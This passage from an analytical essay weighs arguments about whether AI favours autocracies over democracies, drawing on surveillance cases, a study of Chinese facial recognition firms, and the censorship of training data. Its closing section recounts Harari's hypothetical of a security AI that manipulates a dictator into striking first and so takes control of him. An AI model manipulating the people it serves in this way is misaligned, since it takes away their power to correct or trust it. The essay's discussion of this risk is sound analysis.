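Lawmakers have had less effect. Nine Democratic senators urged ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, but the agency did not. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee drafted a bill, described in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, that would restrict such apps to ports of entry. Even at the border, Congress has decided less than Scharre's account of Dulles implies. An October 2025 rule extends photography to all foreigners entering and leaving the country, and CBP justifies it with laws more than two decades old.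 An ACLU lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country* objects that Congress could not have had facial recognition in mind when the technology was in its infancy. Most public comments opposed the proposal, but DHS made no substantive changes.

The courts have been slow. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued over an immigration operation that had begun four months earlier. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges a "Biometric Scanning Policy" along with patrols, arrests without warrants and the use of riot control weapons. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on November 30. She found that the state and city lacked standing because many agents had left before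 the suit was filed and future misconduct was speculative. She added that she "does not condone" the government's conduct and gave them until February 1 to try again.

Her ruling therefore does not decide whether the scans are legal. Someone whose photograph the government holds might have a stronger claim to standing than a state. But a court that can act only against a continuing operation will struggle to control one that ends after a few months, even though the records are kept for 15 years.

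These events support part of Peter McCluskey's objection in *Book review*, his hostile review on LessWrong. He grants that Scharre's remarks about American checks and balances are mostly true but thinks Scharre selected them to overstate the difference between the two countries. Dulles was a favorable choice because a border checkpoint has posted rules and a narrow purpose. Mobile Fortify fails Scharre's test of legitimacy because the public learned of it from a leak. The difference between the countries is still large. Americans can read the government's documents, sue it and vote against it, while detainees in Xinjiang had no such recourse. But so far, the American checks have done more to reveal the scans than to limit them. They are weakest for the immigrants the app is meant to find, since noncitizens cannot vote in federal elections.

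Siddarth's complaint that Scharre calls for a democratic agenda without supplying one has become stronger for the same reason. Scharre bases the legitimacy of democratic surveillance on public participation, but Siddarth replies that citizens have few ways to take part in decisions about AI. She suggests, among other things, an international body, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to track AI's effects on society. Such a body could inform lawmakers, but it would not have stopped ICE. A more direct remedy would be a law that forbids an agency to scan faces until the legislature has approved the use, because the agency could then no longer keep scanning while lawmakers delay.

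### If the state no longer needs its citizens

Harari's premise about work raises a deeper difficulty, because Scharre lists what courts, newspapers, legislatures and civic groups do but does not explain why a government should keep obeying them. It may do so partly because it needs its people, who pay taxes, staff the offices, and can strike or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI could do most of this work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens, and the institutions that represent them might continue to exist without real power.

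The book does not appear to answer this objection, given McCluskey's complaint about how it treats automation. Siddarth also lists support for workers displaced by AI among the questions it leaves out. This gap was easier to excuse in 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now.

Later writers have developed the argument that Harari sketched. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on human labor and cooperation. As AI replaces these, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if nobody stages a coup and every AI system does what its owner wants. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or bargain with them over taxes, and Drago and Laine expect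 AI revenue to have the same effect on governments and companies.

Scharre could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a source of income that does not depend on most citizens. But Norwegians still have leverage because they work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, and full automation would remove that leverage. The objection therefore depends on whether votes and courts can bind a government that does not need its citizens' labor, taxes or service. No democracy has yet been in that position.

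An autocracy has even fewer checks on surveillance than a democracy. In Xinjiang, exhausted officials filed false reports, which was one of the few limits on the system that did not depend on the rulers' consent. Software that replaced those officials would remove that limit.

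## Whether centralized power makes better use of AI

The false reports that exhausted officials filed in Xinjiang spared some villagers but also misled the government. This matters for Harari's third premise, that AI could turn the concentration of information from a handicap into an advantage. For that to happen, an autocracy would have to build better AI by collecting better data, and that AI would have to help its ruler decide well. Either could happen without the other, so a government might have the world's best facial recognition and still misjudge its own economy.

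### Population and data

Scharre disagrees with people who expect China to have an advantage in data. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, he granted that China has more internet users than the United States or Europe, but argued that the number of users a company has matters more than the number in a country. In 2023, Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide, while the Chinese messaging app WeChat had 1.2 billion. Apart from TikTok, Chinese apps had struggled to attract users abroad.

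Beijing also limits what personal data Chinese companies may collect. Scharre attributes this partly to a series of privacy scandals and partly to the party's wish to keep its spying powers to itself. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and Americans have let companies take much of their data with little protest.

These points address a claim about companies, but Harari's claim is mainly about governments. A privacy rule for WeChat does not bind the police, and Facebook's users are of little help to the US government unless Facebook hands over their data.

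Scharre argues more convincingly that data for one task rarely helps with another. More pictures of Chinese faces do not make software good at recognizing other faces, which is why CloudWalk wanted pictures of Zimbabwean ones. Nor do they help train a program to fly a fighter aircraft. Jason Matheny, then director of a technology policy center at Georgetown University, likewise said that data is not "a general-purpose resource," according to CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*. If so, files on a billion people give a government an advantage only in tasks that require that kind of data.

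### What police data did for Chinese companies

Surveillance is the most obvious of those tasks, and the data does seem to help there. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese facial recognition firms made more commercial products after gaining access to police data, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. A firm that wins a police contract can often work with video from street cameras, which shows the same faces many times from different angles. It can train a program on the video and then sell a version to shops that want to track their customers. Few firms could collect similar data themselves. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data.

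A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, any of which could help a firm grow. The economists therefore compared firms that had all won police contracts, but in places with different numbers of cameras. They identified 7,837 facial recognition firms, most of which had no government contract. They called a firm's first police contract data-rich if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form,

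effect of data = (extra products after a data-rich contract) − (extra products after a data-scarce contract).

Over three years, the first number was about 7.7 commercial products and the second about 5.8. The difference of 1.9 products is 20.2 percent of what the firms had made before. For government products, the difference was 2.9, or 51.9 percent.

The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, where connections matter most, and when they looked only at firms whose first contract was outside their home province. Firms also seem to value the data, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts and offered lower prices. But the economists inferred the data transfers from the number of cameras and did not observe them directly.

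A more serious limit is that the study, like "AI-tocracy," covers only Chinese firms, so it cannot compare autocracies with democracies. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* said the research found that states like China may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in facial recognition. In the published study, Beraja and colleagues only ask whether surveillance states have such an advantage.

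They also suggest that health and satellite data could help companies in the same way, and democracies collect both. Their example is a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. Even Harari's case of compulsory DNA sequencing has a voluntary counterpart. UK Biobank, a British research project, has sequenced the whole genomes of about 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers use the data, though 500,000 is far fewer than a billion people.

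### Models trained on almost everything

Much of this argument dates from a time when companies built most AI systems for a single task. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued, as Scharre does, that dominance in one kind of AI, such as choosing short videos for teenagers, does not easily carry over to another, such as autonomous weapons. Newer systems have weakened that argument. A company now trains one large model on text and images from much of the internet, then adapts it to particular jobs with far fewer examples. Because the same model can translate, write software and describe photographs, data on one subject can improve its work on others.

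This does not support Harari's version, because most of the data such a model initially needs is public, and companies in any country can collect it. A police archive of faces will not make a model much better at writing software. Some recent progress has also needed little human data. Models attempt problems in mathematics and programming, a computer checks the answers, and the models learn from the attempts that succeed. AlphaZero, the chess program in Harari's essay, also learned without studying human games, but it needed computing power.

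Private data still matters when a company adapts a general model to a specialized job such as predicting disease. A state that holds everyone's medical records could gain an advantage there, which is a much smaller claim than Harari's.

### Chips, researchers and the Pentagon

If computing power matters more than data on citizens, the United States is well placed. When Scharre's book appeared, China was importing over $400 billion worth of chips a year and could not make the most advanced ones. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines for the most advanced chip-printing method. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them. Scharre said that without such hardware, China "simply can't compete" at the most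 advanced level.

That was too strong. In late 2026 the most capable public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, about where Scharre put them in 2023. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the gap. The chip controls may have helped keep China from catching up, but they have not kept it out of the competition. China has not overtaken the United States either. Scharre thought it could do so within a decade, and most of that decade is still to come.

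The other great American advantage Scharre identifies is talent. He says that 90 percent of the Chinese students who earn a doctorate in computer science in the United States stay there, and that cutting off this flow would be one of the biggest mistakes Washington could make. This advantage comes partly from the political system, since some researchers probably leave China for freedom as well as for money and good universities. But a democracy can lose it by refusing visas. The advantage in chips has even less to do with democracy. It comes from decades of industrial history and the cooperation of allies, and an autocracy that was home to ASML would have much of it too. So the American lead is good evidence that population and surveillance do not decide the competition, but much weaker evidence that democracies are better at AI.

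Neither the United States nor China has a clear institutional advantage. Scharre describes them as evenly matched in bringing commercial AI into their armed forces, and his examples from the Pentagon are mixed. One startup had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires, and eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, a contractor large enough to handle the paperwork. But in a Pentagon competition, a little-known company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin in simulated air combat, and its program then defeated a human pilot without being hit.

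American employees can also refuse to help. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Scharre says military leaders panicked because they feared losing access to commercial AI and falling behind China, where employees who wrote a protest letter would go to jail. The Pentagon lost the help of a leading AI company, but only for a time. New defense startups were eager for the work, and by 2023 all the major technology companies, including Google, were working with the military.

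That recovery suggests that a system with many independent companies is resilient, because one company's refusal could delay the Pentagon but not stop it. Harari could still reply that a central government would have avoided the delay. The episode is also weak evidence on whether dissent leads to better decisions, because Google's staff objected to the project's purpose. Dissent helps a government most when it brings information the government lacks, and getting such information is autocracies' greatest difficulty.

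### The dictator's dilemma

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes the dictator's dilemma as a conflict between two aims. Rulers want to stop their opponents from organizing, so they censor. They also want to know what people are angry about, because hidden anger can turn a small incident into a revolution, as it did in East Germany in 1989 and later in Tunisia. But people who fear punishment do not say what they think. Some autocracies therefore run opinion polls whose results only officials may see, or set up petition systems.

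Officials conceal things as well. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize China from 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese growth figures, found a milder form of the same problem. Central leaders use growth to judge local officials, and the gap between reported growth and growth in electricity use widened in years when provincial leaders changed.

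Harari argues that central control used to work poorly because nobody could process so much information fast enough. AI can solve that problem, but processing false information faster does not make it accurate. A computer using China's inflated harvest reports from 1958, for example, could have set grain quotas that people did not have enough grain to meet.

AI may still help a ruler bypass his officials. Molly Roberts, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, points out that a government that uses machines for surveillance depends less on people with interests of their own. Satellites can estimate a harvest, and electricity meters can expose an inflated growth figure. But satellites can't show what people think of the government, and officials can tamper with instruments. In 2016, some officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality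 monitors to make the air look cleaner.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make the dilemma worse by feeding a ruler's errors back to him. A machine learning program adjusts by comparing its predictions with what happens, which goes wrong when the predictions themselves change the evidence. If a program sends more police to neighborhoods with many past arrests, the police will make more arrests there, and the program will treat those arrests as confirmation of its predictions.

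Two neighborhoods might have the same amount of crime even though police happened to make 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. A program that divides 100 officers in proportion to arrests will send 60 to the first and 40 to the second. If each officer makes one arrest, the next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, and the data will never show that the neighborhoods are alike. Something similar could happen in Xinjiang, where police detained people for receiving foreign phone calls. A program trained on the record of detentions would treat foreign calls as a sign of extremism, and each new detention would seem to confirm it.

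Democracies have such loops too, but people who notice one can protest or sue with some chance of success, while in an autocracy the leaders may never hear of it. This mechanism could mislead a ruler, but Farrell himself says the essay's bold arguments are better described as "plausibility claims."

The same lack of complaints makes surveillance hard to adjust. Software that flags suspects needs a threshold, just as facial recognition does. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that rulers who set it low punish innocent people and cause a backlash, while those who set it high miss real threats. They argue that China alternates between the two. A government could find a better setting if it knew whom it had wrongly accused, but those people have good reason to keep quiet.

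The dilemma makes an autocracy more likely to make bad decisions, but a large and capable state can survive many of them. The Communist Party survived the Great Leap Forward, and China's economy later grew quickly for decades although officials inflated some of the figures.

### Censored training data

The best test of whether AI avoids the dilemma concerns censorship. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem." People under repression avoid saying what they think, so a program has few examples of dissent to learn from. According to Farrell, Yang tested this by taking 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scoring them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Yang found that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during a political crisis, when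 people start to write what they had kept to themselves. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy.

Collecting more data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for people who stay silent. Suppose 30 of every 100 people are angry with the government, but only 3 of those 30 dare to post about it, while the other 70 all post something cheerful. Then 3 of the 73 posts, or about 4 percent, are angry. Ten million posts would give a more precise estimate of that 4 percent than ten thousand would, but the true share of angry people would still be 30 percent. Harari's comparison between data on a billion people and data on a million therefore works only if the billion are as frank as the million.

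Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government could not delete them, did make the software much more accurate. Autocracies can thus use data from free countries to replace some of what they have made scarce at home. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks this helps them less than this result suggests, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms. He says this is one reason human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data also flows the other way, so models built in democracies learn from text that Chinese censorship and propaganda have shaped.

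Language models have probably reduced the problem for censors. They are trained on huge amounts of uncensored text, which contains far more dissent than Weibo posts alone. Yang argued in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem. He is more likely to be right about the other half of the dilemma, finding out what people believe, because a model that can recognize criticism still cannot count the critics who stay silent.

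Censorship has also hurt Chinese models less than one might expect. Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who also studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that these models perform very well on most tasks. But censorship can still disrupt harmless requests. When Pan was asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, the conversation touched on Mao, and the app deleted all of it, including the ticket prices. Some of this filtering happens in the app and not in the model, though, so officials could presumably use the same model without it.

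### Advisers who cannot plot

AI might ease the dilemma in another way, by replacing the people whom a ruler has to trust. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A dictator who has repressed his opponents has more to lose if he falls, so he picks subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions as a result. A capable AI that always obeyed would remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because the ruler could get competent advice without fearing a coup. This may be the best argument for Harari's third premise, but it assumes that AI will obey, which Harari no longer takes for granted.

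In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari still thinks AI could make concentrated information an advantage, but he also describes how a dictator could lose control of the AI. He imagines a ruler whose security algorithm warns that the defense minister is about to kill him and asks for permission to strike first. If the ruler ignores the warning, the minister may kill him, but if he always believes the algorithm, it controls him. Harari compares this ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for information. In a democracy, an AI that learned to manipulate the president would still have to deal with the legislature, the courts and the press.

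Harari also warns that a regime cannot frighten a chatbot into silence as it can a person. This worry looks weaker now, since Pan found that Chinese models stopped answering questions on banned subjects after the government ordered companies to censor them. The problem of the four o'clock warning is harder, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check a model's goals, and few people around a dictator would dare to tell him his AI is wrong. He could have several rival systems check one another, as some dictators do with their secret police, or let AI advise him only on minor matters. But with either precaution, he would give up some of the centralization that was supposed to be his advantage.
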